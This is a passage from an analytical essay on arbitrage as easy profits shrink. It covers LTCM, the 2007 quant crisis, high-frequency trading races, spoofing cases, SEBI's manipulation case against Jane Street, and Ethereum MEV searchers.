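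On 21 August, LTCM lost $550 million in one day, as its swap trades moved against it and Ciena and Tellabs called off a merger it had bet heavily on. It lost $1.8 billion in August as a whole, which left it with $2.3 billion. Trades that had seemed unrelated were losing money together. The correlation between them, which is 0 for unrelated trades and 1 for trades that move in lockstep, rose from 0.1 or less to about 0.7.

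One of those trades involved Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that divided the income of a single business in a fixed ratio. Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than they should have relative to Shell's, and LTCM bet that this premium would shrink. During the crisis it rose above 17%. The premium vanished in 2001, but LTCM couldn't hold the trade until then.

In September, LTCM wrote to its investors asking for more money, and the letter was on the internet within minutes. Banks that expected the fund to fail valued its trades as unfavourably as they could, because this entitled them to more collateral. On 23 September, fourteen firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The old owners' share was worth about $400 million. If the $2.7 billion had still been in the fund, the same losses would have left about $3 billion, and perhaps the banks would have been less quick to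 demand collateral.

#### Was it crowding, or just panic?

A general panic could have caused many of these losses without any crowding, so MacKenzie looked for prices that would move differently under the two explanations. One was the swap spread, the gap between the fixed interest rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond. A panic should widen this gap everywhere, while crowding should widen it most where arbitrageurs had bet on it narrowing and now had to close their positions.

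Between early summer and September, the spread rose by 0.40 percentage points in Britain and 0.23 in the United States, both countries where LTCM had made that bet. It rose by only 0.07 points in Japan, where the fund was neutral, and 0.06 in France, where it had bet the other way. This is good evidence that the imitators' selling made the crisis worse, though the price data came from JWM Partners, LTCM's successor, whose managers had reason to prefer this explanation.

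The September 2001 attacks caused another rush to safety, and JWM Partners roughly broke even that month on similar trades. Far fewer firms held such trades by then, but JWM also used less leverage, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to crowding.

### Buying yesterday's losers

By 2007, hedge funds were using computers to trade hundreds or thousands of shares at once. These quantitative funds, or "quants", suffered sudden losses in August of that year. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple version of the funds' trading to try to explain the losses.

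Every day, their strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. Suppose share A rose 3% yesterday, share B rose 1% and share C fell 1%. The average was a 1% rise, so the strategy sells A short, buys the same amount of C and takes no position in B. If all three shares then fall by 5%, the loss on C and the gain on A cancel out. The strategy makes money if C does better than A.

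It often does, partly because investors overreact to news. The strategy also makes money by trading with people in a hurry, since someone who has to sell C today will accept a poor price. It loses money when yesterday's losers keep losing, as they do when a large fund spends several days selling the same shares.

Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on US shares from 1995 to August 2007. They then calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed each year to match the strategy's 1998 return. They counted both sides of the trade, so $100 of purchases and $100 of short sales on $100 of capital is leverage of 2.

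| Year | Average daily return at leverage of 2 | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | 9.0 |

The simulated return of 1.38% a day in 1995 ignores trading costs and assumes daily trading in nearly 5,000 different shares, which no fund could have done at the time. Actual profits may therefore have fallen less sharply than the simulated ones.

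Markets had become calmer by 2006, but not by enough to offset the risk from more leverage. The standard deviation of the strategy's daily returns, a measure of how much they vary, fell from 0.84% in 1998 to 0.52% in 2006. Leverage of 8 would have raised the 2006 figure to about 2.1%, so a fund that borrowed enough to earn its 1998 return would have been taking about two and a half times as much day-to-day risk as in 1998.

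### Four days in August

Khandani and Lo used leverage of 8 to estimate what a fund might have lost. The last column below applies their daily returns to $100 invested at the start of 7 August.

| Date in 2007 | Return at leverage of 2 | Return at leverage of 8 | What is left of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95 |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | $85 |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | $75 |
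| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that kept all its positions ended the four days with a survivable 7% loss. A fund that sold half of them on the evening of the 9th would have ended with about $84, and one that sold everything would have had $75. Cutting risk was sensible for each fund, but their combined selling added to the losses, and the funds that sold missed part of the recovery.

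The main US share index rose on 7 and 8 August, so a falling market can't explain how the losses began. Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or a bank's trading desk suddenly sold a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to cover losses on risky mortgages. Other quants had studied the same historical data and bought many of the same shares, so they lost money too. The rebound suggests that the selling had only temporarily pushed prices away from their usual level. If the strategy had stopped working, there would have been no reason for such a large recovery.

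The size of the simulated losses is plausible. Newspapers reported that one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

Khandani and Lo ran the same strategy through August 1998 and found that LTCM's troubles had no discernible effect on it. They suggest that by 2007 more money was invested in these trades, funds were using more leverage, and more firms held both shares and the kinds of debt that were causing trouble elsewhere.

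### Did thin profits cause the borrowing?

Khandani and Lo had no access to the records of funds, their brokers or their lenders, so the leverage of 9 is an estimate of what a fund would have needed in 2007. They also inferred the forced sale from simulated losses, and they admit that several funds might instead have chosen to reduce their risk at the same time. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of share trades to date the selling more precisely, to a short burst on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. This makes their account of the selling more convincing, but it doesn't explain why the funds had borrowed.

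Other changes besides competition also reduced profits. Exchanges had started pricing shares in cents instead of larger fractions of a dollar, small investors were trading less, and markets had become calmer. Khandani and Lo write that managers typically borrowed more as their strategies became less profitable, because investors had come to expect a certain return. That explanation is reasonable, but the number of these funds was also growing rapidly, so some of the extra leverage could have come from new funds that borrowed heavily from the start.

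Easy credit could also explain the increased borrowing. The Working Group found that before the 1998 crisis, banks competing for hedge funds' business appeared to have relaxed their demands for collateral. A fund can't reach leverage of 26 unless its lenders allow it, and if borrowing is cheap enough, it might want that much leverage whether its spreads are wide or narrow.

I put more weight on LTCM as evidence that thin profits affected a decision, because its managers said they had too much capital for the opportunities available. The fall in profits is much better measured for the quants, but their response to it is mostly inferred. In both cases people decided how much to borrow, even when computers chose the shares.

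Once some funds borrow more, the others have a reason to follow. Khandani and Lo compare this to an arms race. If every fund agreed to cut its leverage, a crash would be less likely, but any one fund could then break the agreement and report better returns than its rivals.

### The ones that left

Some managers shrank their funds. CNNfn reported that George Soros, Paul Tudor Jones and Bruce Kovner had made decisions similar to Meriwether's. But returning capital isn't proof of caution, as LTCM shows. A fund that returns a third of its capital and keeps all its positions raises its leverage by half. To keep its leverage unchanged, it would also have to sell a third of its positions.

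Of the 1,451 hedge funds that Edwards counted between 1989 and 1996, 533 had disappeared by the end. In the year before they closed, these funds underperformed the average fund by about 1 percentage point a month. Some may have run out of easy profits while others made bad bets, and the totals don't separate the two.

Salomon's US arbitrage desk is the clearest example of traders leaving this kind of arbitrage, and its exit helped start the losses at the firms that stayed. Many others left only after the losses. Traders MacKenzie interviewed said that by 2001 other firms may have had only a tenth as much capital in it as in 1998.

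## High-frequency trading: speed, spoofing and the Jane Street dispute

High-frequency firms compete for price gaps that close in a fraction of a second, whereas LTCM could wait months for two prices to meet. One of the simplest gaps is between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund that trades around New York, both of which track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to follow, and anyone quick enough can buy the fund and sell the future for a nearly certain profit.

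Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this pair from 2005 to 2011. They valued the whole trade at about $75 million a year. Over that period, competition shortened the typical gap from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 7 milliseconds, which made gaps much harder to catch, but the profit from each one stayed about the same.

### Why competition doesn't use up the profit

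Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for $100.00, and then public news makes the share worth $100.02. Six equally fast firms, including the seller, see the news at once. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other five try to buy. The cancellation arrives first only one time in six, and the rest of the time a rival gains 2 cents at the seller's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

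If one of the six buys faster equipment, it wins every race until the others buy the same equipment. Then each wins one race in six again, but with higher costs. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, counted these races using London Stock Exchange records of every message it received and sent over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The records include failed attempts to buy or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out because they arrive too late to change anything.

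A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares.

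Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of losses, because they took part in nearly all the races. The average race was worth about £2, but there were enough of them to total roughly £1,000 a day per stock. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later, so even this trade carried some risk.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in profit across the world's stock markets, before the cost of cables, computers and engineers. They extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in one country more than a decade ago, so the true figure could be quite different today.

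So the profit was still there, but it had become costlier to win. If six firms share $60 million a year equally, each can spend up to $10 million a year on speed before it would do better to leave. An outsider with slower equipment would find no easy profit. Someone who measured only the price gaps would miss this, because they would see no change since 2005. The spending doesn't make any single trade riskier, because a firm that loses a race usually has its order cancelled.

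### Slowing the race down

Budish and colleagues blamed the exchanges' rules for the race and proposed frequent batch auctions instead. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price.

In the earlier example, the five firms that want the $100.00 share would no longer gain anything by being first. They would have to outbid each other, so the price would rise to almost $100.02 and the seller would lose very little. Speed would still matter if the news came just before the auction closed. But a tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so being 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would help a firm with about one piece of news in 10,000.

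The main objection is that an exchange can't easily do this alone. Prices elsewhere keep moving while its orders wait, so traders may prefer an exchange where they can act immediately. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers beside their own, both of which would become less valuable. Regulators could make every exchange switch together, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on whether to act or how. Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite in 2020, replacing its batch auctions with continuous trading.

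The benefit would also be small for any one investor. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut trading costs by 17%, or about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

### Merging, leaving and holding on for longer

For a while, the most successful high-frequency trading firms almost never had a losing day. When Virtu applied to sell shares to the public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days.

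The industry then consolidated. Getco, one of the largest high-frequency firms, merged with the broker Knight Capital in 2013, and Virtu bought the combined company in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. That year, DRW also bought RGM Advisors, and Quantlab bought Teza's high-frequency business.

The rising cost of speed is probably only part of the explanation. Knight needed rescuing because faulty software had lost it more than $400 million in less than an hour in 2012. Markets were also unusually calm in 2017, and traders have fewer gaps to exploit when prices barely move. When the pandemic made prices swing wildly in 2020, Virtu earned more than $1 billion, which would be unlikely if competition had permanently used up the profit.

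Some firms moved to slower trades. Teza kept its hedge fund, which held positions for longer. Hudson River Trading kept competing on speed but added mid-frequency strategies, which can hold positions for hours or days.

Holding a position for longer increases market risk. The typical size of a price move grows roughly with the square root of time, so a position held for a full American trading day of 23,400 seconds faces swings about 150 times as large as one held for a second. Holding for longer also ties up more capital. A firm that buys $1 million of shares every minute and sells them a minute later needs about $1 million, while a firm that keeps everything until the market closes needs up to $390 million.

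This looks like the shift from safe profit to market risk that the theory predicts, but the same firms could have made that shift even if easy profits had not shrunk. Years of profit had left them with more capital than they could use in speed races worth a few pounds each, and better forecasting made slower trades more attractive. Telling these explanations apart would require trade-by-trade profit data, which none of these firms has published.

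### How to fake demand

Holding positions longer is legal, but some traders have turned to spoofing, which adds rule risk. Suppose buyers are offering $100 for a futures contract and sellers are asking $101. A trader with ten contracts wants to sell at $101 without waiting.

1. The trader offers the ten contracts for sale at $101.
2. The trader also places orders to buy 500 contracts at $99. Everyone can see these orders, but they are just far enough from the current price that nobody is likely to accept them.
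3. Other traders' programs detect many more buyers than sellers and predict a price rise. One of them pays $101 for the ten contracts.
4. The trader cancels the 500 orders, often within a fraction of a second.
5. The trader then does the reverse, displaying a large order to sell while buying ten contracts back at $100.

The round trip earns $10. But if a large seller turns up during step 2, the trader may end up with 500 unwanted contracts at $99. If the price then fell to $98, the trader would lose $500, as much as fifty successful rounds would earn. Spoofing can therefore be risky even where nobody polices it.

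Cancelling orders isn't an offence in itself. A firm that makes honest offers has to cancel them constantly, or faster rivals will trade against them at outdated prices. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, prosecutors therefore have to show what the trader intended when placing the order. They do this with patterns of orders, messages between colleagues and the design of the software.

### Three prosecutions

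In 2011 Michael Coscia commissioned programs that placed small real orders and large fake ones in several futures markets, and he made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders as decoys. Other traders filled about a third of the small orders and well under 1% of the large ones. Coscia agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle with the CFTC in 2013. In November 2015 a jury convicted him in the first criminal trial under the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on spoofing, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in July 2016.

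Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from his parents' house in west London, using customised software that kept large sell orders close to the market price and moved them away before anyone could accept them. American prosecutors said this contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Economists still dispute how much he contributed. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016. He agreed to give up $12.9 million in gains and pay the CFTC a $25.7 million penalty. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

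JPMorgan agreed in September 2020 to pay $920 million over about eight years of spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US government bonds. The traders mostly placed their orders by hand. In August 2023 judges sentenced two of them to prison, Gregg Smith for two years and Michael Nowak for a year and a day.

#### Had honest trading stopped paying?

The prosecutors had to prove intent, so they had no particular reason to investigate whether the traders' legitimate profits had fallen. The public record contains little evidence either way for Coscia. JPMorgan was one of the biggest dealers in gold and silver, so it seems unlikely to have run out of legitimate business. But its traders' incentives differed from the bank's, since a good year could raise their pay and the bank would bear most of any fine.

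Sarao comes closest to fitting the theory. He resented high-frequency firms, accused them of manipulating prices themselves, and complained to the exchange about them. He had his software built in 2009, while such firms were taking over the market he traded in. But prosecutors put his profits over the following years at about $40 million, roughly three times what he later admitted to making illegally, so his case is better evidence of a grudge against faster rivals than of thin profits.

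Weak enforcement is a simpler explanation for all three. Before 2010 the law on spoofing was vague, and JPMorgan's traders spoofed for years without serious consequences. The franchise-value argument leads to the same conclusion, because a valuable business doesn't deter cheating if the chance of losing it is close to zero. Discovering spoofing doesn't require a motive either, since simulated trading agents have learned it by trial and error.

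### 17 January 2024

A spoofer's orders are false because the spoofer doesn't want them filled. The dispute between India's markets regulator, SEBI, and the American trading firm Jane Street is harder to judge because every trade was real.

The Jane Street dispute concerns options on the Bank Nifty, an index of twelve Indian bank shares. A call option gains value when the index rises and a put option when it falls, so a trader can profit from a fall by selling calls and buying puts. The final payment depends on the index, and so on the prices of the banks' shares. SEBI estimated that on 17 January 2024 the market in these options was 98 times as large as the market in the shares themselves, according to Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. That difference is tempting for a manipulator, because moving the share prices can change payments in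 the much larger options market.

Global Trading also gives SEBI's account of Jane Street's trades that day. In the morning, the firm bought about $500 million of the banks' shares and futures, and the index rose 1.3% from its open to its high. Meanwhile, the firm sold calls and bought puts, which together gave it the same exposure to a fall as shorting $4.5 billion of the index. Shortly before noon, it began selling shares and futures, and it sold about $618 million in total. The index ended the day 2.4% below its high.

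SteelEye's *Jain Street Fine*, a summary of SEBI's order, has the results in rupees:

| | Shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2024 | −0.62 billion | +7.35 billion |
| All 15 days with this pattern | −2.0 billion | +39.1 billion |

On 17 January the firm lost about $7 million on one side and made about $88 million on the other. SEBI argues that the loss was the cost of moving the index. It also alleges that on a few other days Jane Street traded heavily towards the close to push the final index level in its favour. Kansal (2025), in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*, counts 18 days altogether between January 2023 and March 2025, all of them option expiry days.

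On 3 July 2025 SEBI issued an interim order that barred Jane Street from Indian markets and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, which it called unlawful gains. This was about $570 million, compared with the $4.3 billion the firm made from trading in India in a little over two years, according to Fortune (2025). SEBI had not yet heard the firm's side, so the order is an accusation with temporary penalties rather than a verdict.

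### One pattern, two explanations

Reuters (2025) reported that Jane Street told its staff this was "basic index arbitrage trading". That description has some basis. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike price amounts to selling the index at a fixed price, so options imply a price for the index. *More than arb*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the implied price was 1.1% higher than the price of the underlying shares when the market opened that morning.

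Suppose the shares cost $100 and the options let a trader sell the same shares for $101.10. The trader buys the shares, sells through the options and makes $1.10 whether the market rises or falls. Buying raises the share price and selling lowers the price available through the options, so the gap closes. The trader can then unwind both positions. So an honest arbitrageur would also buy bank shares in the morning, bet against the index through options, and sell the shares later.

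In a pure arbitrage, the two sides match in size and the trader has almost no exposure to the index. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street's two sides were so unequal that a 1% rise in the index would have cost it about $45 million. At least part of the position was therefore a directional bet.

That alone doesn't make it manipulation. A trader might think the options were overpriced and sell more of them than it could hedge in the much smaller share market. According to a source in *More than arb*, Jane Street was running several strategies at once, and the combination may have led to SEBI's accusation. A firm that arbitraged part of the gap and separately bet on a fall could make the same trades as a manipulator.

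#### What if the trades were smaller?

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) gives the gain from manipulation as the size of the position multiplied by the price change the trader causes, minus the cost of causing it. Suppose a trader buys $100 of shares, which pushes the index up by 1%, and sells $900 of the index through options at the inflated price. The trader then sells the shares, and the index falls back. The options earn $9, so if the shares lose $1, the trader makes $8.

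Alex Gerko, who runs the rival trading firm XTX, proposed asking whether a strategy would still work if every trade were a hundred times smaller. This test works well on these two examples. The arbitrageur buys $1 of shares instead of $100 and earns 1.1 cents, the same rate of return. The manipulator also buys $1 of shares, but this is too little to move the index, so the $9 of options earn nothing.

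The test is difficult to apply to 17 January because it depends on how much of the 1.3% rise Jane Street caused. Gerko estimated that a $200 million imbalance would move the index by more than 0.4%. If the effect grows in proportion to the amount bought, $500 million would move it by at least 1%, which is most of the rise. But researchers often assume that the effect grows with the square root of the amount, which gives only about 0.6%, or half the rise. Jane Street rejects SEBI's own measure of its effect on prices as "disconnected from actual market dynamics", according to Upstox. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that the firm's lawyer also told the tribunal that the bank shares had risen while the firm was selling.

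Gerko competes with Jane Street, so his view isn't neutral. *Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims*, also in Risk.net, found that market-makers tended to side with SEBI while bankers accepted the arbitrage explanation. Most people wanted more details before deciding.

#### Honest trades move prices too

Even if Jane Street did move the index, that alone wouldn't show it acted dishonestly, because honest hedging can also move prices. *When Hedging Changes the Payoff* (Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2026) models a dealer that has sold call options and buys shares to protect itself. The purchases push up the share price, which increases what the dealer owes on the options and so changes how many shares it needs. A large enough hedge can even make an option pay out when it would otherwise have expired worthless.

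They also define manipulation formally. Suppose share prices are fair, meaning that nobody should expect to profit just by buying shares and selling them again. Any profit a trader can still expect from doing this must come from their own effect on the price. But this definition would miss the conduct SEBI describes, because Jane Street's share trades lost money on their own. One has to consider the shares and options together, and then decide why the firm bought the shares.

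Sumit Agrawal, a former SEBI official, told DealStreetAsia that the regulator would have to prove "not just impact, but intent". Coscia's programmer could testify about the purpose of the decoy orders, but no comparable evidence about Jane Street's share purchases has become public.

The two explanations are also hard to separate statistically. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tested seven detection models on 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which SEBI had identified as manipulated. Only 19–27% of the days the models flagged were on SEBI's list. SEBI might have missed manipulation on some of the other days, but the alleged manipulation was also hard to detect because it looked much like ordinary volatile trading.

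### Still arguing over the documents

After Jane Street deposited the money, SEBI lifted the trading ban on 21 July 2025 but still ordered the firm not to manipulate the market. More than a year later, Jane Street had not resumed trading in India.

The firm has appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, where the argument so far has been mostly about evidence. According to Kochuveedan (2026), in *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, Jane Street told the tribunal that two earlier reviews, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, had found no manipulation. Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 17 January. SEBI set up a new team in December 2024 after receiving a complaint, which Jane Street wants to see.

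Jane Street also wants complete order records, including who was on the other side of each trade. SEBI replied that the identities are irrelevant because it doesn't accuse Jane Street of colluding with those traders, and that its investigation is still under way. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal finished hearing the dispute and said it would rule later, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). That ruling will decide which records the firm gets to see, and it is still undecided whether the trades were manipulation.

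### Was Jane Street running out of easy profits?

In April 2024, Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had left to work there, accusing them of taking a secret strategy for trading Indian options. Jane Street said the strategy had earned about $1 billion in 2023 and that profits had fallen sharply since the traders began competing with it. The two sides settled that December.

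Nobody has established that this was the strategy SEBI objects to, but the dates count against thin profits as the cause. Eight of the alleged days listed in the detection study were in 2023, when Jane Street says the strategy was earning about $1 billion, and 17 January 2024 also came before profits dropped. If SEBI is right, the manipulation began while trading in India was still extremely lucrative.

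## Ethereum: from riskless arbitrage to holding positions

The order records in the Jane Street dispute aren't public, but on the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can look up every completed trade and what the trader paid to go first.

Those records seem to show a move towards risk. Early bots mostly looked for arbitrage that either worked completely or didn't happen at all. Later, much of the money went to firms that bought tokens on the blockchain and sold them elsewhere a second or two afterwards, at whatever price they could get by then.

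### How a trade gets into a block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Whoever decides which transactions go into a block, and in what order, can profit from that decision. Traders call this profit MEV, short for maximal extractable value. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, describe how four parties handle it:

1. A searcher runs bots that look for MEV. When a bot finds some, it sends its transaction to a builder and offers a payment for a good place in the block.
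2. The builder assembles a block from the transactions of searchers and ordinary users, then bids to have that block published.
3. A relay, which both sides have to trust, passes the bid on without revealing what is in the block.
4. A validator, whom the network picks at random for each block, signs the one with the highest bid. The relay then publishes it.

If a searcher finds $100 of MEV, it might pay the builder $80, and the builder might pay the validator $70 of that. More competition among searchers raises the payment to the builder, and more competition among builders raises the payment to the validator. The total is still $100, but the searcher keeps less of it.

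### A trade that can't half-happen

Many decentralised exchanges (DEXs) use pools, which are programs that hold two assets and trade with anyone. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, so the product is 100 million and the price is about $100 per token. If a user spends $10,000 on tokens, the pool then has $110,000, so it keeps 909.1 tokens and the user gets 90.9. The price rises to $121.

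A second pool started out identical and still sells tokens for about $100. A bot buys 45.5 tokens there for $4,762 and sells them in the first pool for $5,238. The prices now match, and the bot has made $476 before fees.

In atomic arbitrage, the bot puts the purchase and the sale into one transaction, which either completes in full or makes neither trade. If a rival trades first and the sale would no longer make money, the program cancels the purchase too. The owner can lose a fee but never ends up holding unwanted tokens, so there is no market risk.

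In 2019, bots bid against each other for these trades in public. Everyone could see transactions waiting for a block, and a bot could replace its own with one that paid a higher fee. *Flash Boys 2.0* records one such contest. The first bot offered 25.10 gwei (billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency) for each unit of computation. A rival appeared about 1.6 seconds later and raised its offer to 28.75. The first bot responded with 28.81 within 55 milliseconds.

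*Flash Boys 2.0* estimated that the simplest trades of this kind had brought in more than $6 million in revenue by then. Some of that came from other people's mistakes. In November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market price, probably because of a typo.

Searchers now mostly send sealed offers to builders instead. The highest offer wins and the losers pay nothing. Wu and Öz describe how some bots on cheaper blockchains, such as Base, send masses of attempts that mostly fail.

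Arbitrage bots have lost most of their revenue to competition. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) analysed 577,264 atomic arbitrages from roughly all of 2023. The bots took in $37.79 million and kept $8.88 million, or 23.5%. At that rate, the bot in the example would keep $112 of its $476. The winning bots in *Flash Boys 2.0* had kept most of their revenue, so margins probably shrank, although the two studies cover different kinds of trades and measure costs differently.

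### Where the margins are thick

The bots differ widely, which the average does not show. Sarenche and Liu sorted 855 bot contracts, the programs that carry out the trades, into three groups. The last column below is calculated from their totals.

| Group | Contracts | Trades | Average profit per trade | Share of revenue kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit per trade | 74 | 3,323 | $374.74 | 76% |
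| Most trades | 88 | 510,620 | $12.79 | 23% |
| Everyone else | 693 | 63,321 | $17.39 | 15% |

The first group earned about thirty times as much per trade as the second. Sarenche and Liu chose the first group for its high profit per trade, which explains some of that gap, so the share of revenue kept is a more informative comparison. Even the least successful contracts in the first group typically kept 36% of their revenue, twice the share kept by the most successful contracts in the second.

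Bots probably keep more of the revenue from rarer opportunities because few rivals find them. If only one bot finds a $500 gap, it can offer the block builder a few dollars and keep the rest, but if ten bots find it, the winner gives the builder most of the $500. At the bottom of the high-volume group, 58 contracts made 357,336 trades and typically kept 1.26% of their revenue, or about $1 a trade, which is very close to the extreme case of ten bots competing for $100.

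A bot in the crowded part of the market could therefore earn more per trade by searching for rarer gaps, without taking on any market risk, since both groups were doing atomic arbitrage. But there are few such gaps, and the high-volume group still made about $74,000 per contract over the year, compared with $17,000 in the high-margin group.

Sarenche and Liu didn't follow contracts from one group to the other, so nobody knows how many operators tried this. They also counted only successful trades, and one operator may own several contracts.

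### Buying first, selling afterwards

CEX-DEX arbitrage uses a price gap between a DEX and a conventional crypto exchange (CEX) such as Binance. Prices on Binance change continuously, but the price in an Ethereum pool can't change until the next block.

1. Ether costs $2,500 in both places, and then rises to $2,505 on Binance.
2. A searcher tries to buy 100 ether from the pool for $250,000. It expects to make $500 and offers the builder $300 of that.
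3. The block arrives with the purchase in it. The searcher owns 100 ether and hasn't sold any of it yet.
4. The searcher sells the ether on Binance. At $2,505 it makes $200 after paying the builder. If the price has slipped to $2,503 it makes nothing, and at $2,501 it loses $200.

The searcher could avoid step 3 by selling on Binance first, but another searcher might then trade in the pool before it, and it would have sold ether without buying any to replace it. Several searchers usually compete for the same price gap, so the blockchain trade is the uncertain one, and it makes sense to wait for that trade to settle before selling on Binance.

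Selling on Binance also pushes the price down. This hardly matters for ether, but it can eliminate much of the profit on a token that few people trade.

Bidding makes the trade riskier even if nobody changes strategy. A searcher that pays the builder $100 of the $500 loses money only if ether falls by more than $4, while one that pays $450 loses money if ether falls by more than 50 cents.

### Estimating a profit from half a trade

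Wu and colleagues studied these trades from August 2023 to March 2025. They could see the purchases on the blockchain but not the matching sales, which were made through private accounts on Binance or elsewhere.

They first looked for transactions that were probably half of a CEX-DEX trade. Each transaction had to be sent privately, include the first trade in its direction in at least one pool in that block, and swap two tokens that were both on Binance. They also removed atomic arbitrage, sandwich trades and bots that serve ordinary customers.

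Next they worked out what each position would have been worth on Binance at every half-second, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it. If a searcher bought x of token A and paid with y of token B, its revenue at time t would be

x × (price of A at t) − y × (price of B at t) − exchange fees

For most searchers, the typical value of this rose to a peak between half a second and two seconds after the block's scheduled time, then fell. For example, if a searcher's trades were usually worth 8 cents per $100 when the block was due, 10 cents a second later and 6 cents after four seconds, Wu and colleagues would assume that the searcher started selling at one second and that its sales then pushed the price down.

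The evidence is indirect, but the fall after the peak was sharp for searchers who traded small tokens and gentle for those who traded big ones, as we would expect if their own selling caused the fall.

The method probably overstates profits, because it picks the best typical moment for each searcher and ignores the cost of the sale. But it also leaves out tokens that aren't on Binance and any private refunds from builders.

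By this estimate, 19 searchers took in $233.8 million from 7,203,560 trades. They paid builders about $144 million and kept about $90 million, or $12.50 a trade. About a fifth of the trades lost money.

### Fewer searchers, more trades

There were 5,000–6,000 of these trades a day in the third quarter of 2023 and 7.2 times as many in early 2025. Meanwhile, the number of active major searchers fell from 23 to 11, and by early 2025 three of them had 90% of the volume. The three were Wintermute, SCP and a searcher that Wu and colleagues nicknamed Kayle, since most operators don't identify themselves.

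| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Trades that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | 26% |
| SCP | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | 23% |
| Kayle | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | 21% |
| Shen | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | 7% |
| Graves | $0.17m | $0.35m | −$0.18m | 86% |

Shen spread its trades among several builders and usually kept about half of its revenue. The other four each sent most of its trades to one builder. Wintermute belongs to the same business as the builder rsync, and SCP to the same business as beaverbuild. Kayle and Graves favoured Titan, which made about half of all Ethereum blocks in May 2026, according to Sarenche and Liu.

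Graves is the only one of the 19 that lost money overall. It paid Titan about twice what it earned, which would make little business sense unless Titan privately returned some of the money.

SCP's margins look thin too, but much of what it paid went back to its own owners through the builder Beaverbuild. Beaverbuild made $66.7 million as a builder, and SCP kept another $11.1 million from trades in Beaverbuild's blocks, for a total of almost $78 million. Measuring only SCP's profits would therefore overstate how much competition had reduced the owners' earnings.

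The searchers whose share of the opportunities shrank had some of the best margins on the trades they got into blocks, but some stopped altogether. The big three could accept smaller margins, and their ties to builders probably helped them get into blocks first.

Wintermute also seems to have responded to thin margins by ending the subsidy to its builder, rsync, rather than by taking more risk. In early 2024 it passed a growing share of its revenue to rsync, apparently so that rsync could outbid other builders. By June Wintermute's typical margin was below 10%. Titan kept growing anyway, rsync's share of blocks fell below 5% by September, and Wintermute's margin recovered.

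### How much of a risk is two seconds?

CEX-DEX arbitrage adds market risk, but it isn't a directional bet, because the searcher is trying to profit from the price gap between the two exchanges and sells as soon as it can.

If ether's volatility is 60% a year, its price typically moves by about 0.013% over 1.5 seconds, or $1.31 on a $10,000 position. Over a day it moves by about 3%, or $314, so a searcher that held its ether until the next day would face swings about 240 times as large.

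Although $1.31 is small compared with the position, it matters when competitors have bid away most of the profit. Wintermute's typical trade made $1.65 after it paid the builder, so an ordinary move in the wrong direction could wipe out most of that.

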